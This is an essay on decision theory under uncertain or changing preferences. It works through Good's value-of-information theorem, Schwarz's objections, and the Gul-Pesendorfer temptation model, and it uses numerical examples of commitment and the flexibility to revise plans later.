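The maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. If an agent waits to learn her utility function before choosing, she can still choose the same act whatever she learns, but she can also choose the act that is best under that function. She gains nothing by waiting only if one act is best under every utility function she might have.

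*Uncertain preferences in rational decision* cites this theorem in discussing uncertainty about preferences. The information need not be conclusive. Suppose the agent can make a trial visit, which she has an 80 per cent chance of enjoying if she will have u1 and a 20 per cent chance of enjoying if she will have u2. She should go if she enjoys the visit and stay if she does not. She will then go with u1 with probability 0.48, stay with u1 with probability 0.12, stay with u2 with probability 0.32, and go with u2, which is worth 0, with probability 0.08. Her expected utility is 4.8 + 0.48 + 1.92 = 7.2, so the visit is worth 1.2, half as much as learning her utility function for certain.

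She might also learn nothing definite and come home with only a vague impression that shifts her probabilities. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's result to this kind of uncertain evidence.

### When waiting does more than inform

Schwarz identifies two assumptions in the proof. The first is that what the agent learns does not affect how much any act is worth in a given state. The second is that her later self revises her probabilities correctly and maximizes expected utility. The formula also uses the same utilities before and after she learns. If the agent's character already settles how she would take to life abroad, and waiting only lets her find out, her case fits both assumptions and the formula. The refined state in which she has u1 was already one of the possible states before she waited, and going is worth 10 in that state whether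 or not she knows she is in it.

If her values change over time, she may make the later choice with a different utility function. Suppose the painter can either sign a binding contract now to paint for life or wait a year, during which there is a 0.3 chance that someone will slip her the pill. By her present values, signing is worth 10 and waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3. By the values she will have when she chooses, waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13. She can't use Good's theorem to decide which figure to use. She could treat the 13 as a benefit of information only if she assumed that the pill teaches her something.

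Waiting may also be useless if the option itself changes her values. In the version of the job offer where going gives her u2 and staying gives her u1, she will know after a year at home that she has u1, and that going is better according to u1. But she won't learn from this how she would value life abroad, because going would replace u1 with u2. If she knew all this at the start, she has learned nothing relevant by waiting. If she doesn't know how moving would change her values, she may be able to find out only by moving, so a contract that lets her return is worth more than a longer deadline.

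Schwarz argues that Good's conclusion can fail even if we grant the two assumptions. In one of his examples, someone prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense, but can first read a summary that names the villain. Her enjoyment doesn't depend on who the villain is, but knowing beforehand would spoil it. Likewise, an agent who investigates every detail of life abroad may destroy the sense of discovery that attracted her. A reader of Schwarz's post replied that reading a novel without knowing the ending is a different act from reading it when one knows. That seems right, but then the information has taken away one of her options, so it was not free.

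### Preferring a smaller menu

Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. He knew what he would want when he heard them, and he made himself unable to act on it. An agent who restricts her future choices in this way violates Kreps's first axiom, because she prefers some menus to larger ones that contain them.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, give a formal model of such preferences. Their example is a person who prefers a vegetarian lunch in the morning but knows that she will crave a hamburger at noon. She values a menu A at:

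U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y), with both maxima taken over the options on A.

Here u ranks the options as she would if she could commit to one, and v measures how tempting each is. At lunchtime she chooses the option with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the highest v on the menu minus the v of the option she chooses. Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 5 and v = 0, while the hamburger has u = 1 and either v = 3 or v = 5.

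| Menu | Hamburger's v is 3 | Hamburger's v is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian dish only | 5 | 5 |
| Hamburger only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 |

With the weaker craving, she eats the vegetarian dish, but resisting the hamburger lowers her utility by 3. With the stronger one, she gives in, so the full menu is no better than a menu with only the hamburger. In both cases she should choose a vegetarian restaurant.

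This model's distinguishing axiom, Set Betweenness, requires the union of two menus to be no better than the better menu and no worse than the worse one. Someone uncertain about her future tastes can violate it. For the agent with the job offer, {Go, Stay} is worth 8.4, which is not between 4.8 and 6, the values of the two single-option menus. The formula therefore describes someone who foresees her temptations and is certain what she will want.

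Gul and Pesendorfer also say that their agent's preferences do not change, because she counts her craving as a burden from the morning on. This makes her different from the painter and from the agents in an older model by Robert Strotz, whose earlier and later selves disagree. She can still behave as they do. If self-control is impossibly hard, she always chooses the most tempting option and values a menu in advance by the u of that option, just as the painter who expects the pill would value a menu of painting and counting grass at only 1. But in Strotz's model, removing an option is clearly an improvement only if every self is better off, whereas for Gul and Pesendorfer removing a temptation benefits the agent. Calling counting grass a temptation assumes that the painter's present values are the right ones, which her later self would deny.

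Most people probably have reasons for both flexibility and commitment. The theory of Dekel and colleagues accommodates both by letting a taste have a negative weight, so that a menu is worse the better it serves that taste. In the lunch formula, u + v has a positive weight and v a negative one. An agent's choices among menus of lotteries also show which tastes she wants to provide for and which she wants to guard against, and there may be several of the latter. In their example, a person who might crave either sweet or salty food could find a menu with a healthy snack and both temptations worse than a menu with the healthy snack and only one temptation, whichever it is. This ranking violates Set Betweenness, and in a later paper Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue that the axiom excludes plausible forms of temptation.

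The left-wing author who is considering an unchangeable will has both kinds of reason. Suppose he now values leaving his money to his chosen health charity at 10. There is a 0.3 chance that he will drift to the right and redirect the money to a cause he now values at 0, and a 0.1 chance that he will discover that the charity is badly run. If it is badly run, leaving the money to that charity would be worth 2, and leaving it to another health charity would be worth 8.

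| Type of will | Expected utility by his present values |
|---|---|
| Unchangeable | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 |
| Freely changeable | 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 8 = 6.8 |
| Changeable only to another health charity | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8 |

The last will is best because it lets him act on what he learns about charities but not on a change in his politics. But it is best only by his present values. Suppose that after drifting to the right he would value the charity at 0 and the new cause at 10. If he gave his present and later values equal weight, each would be worth 5, and he would gain nothing by binding himself against the drift.
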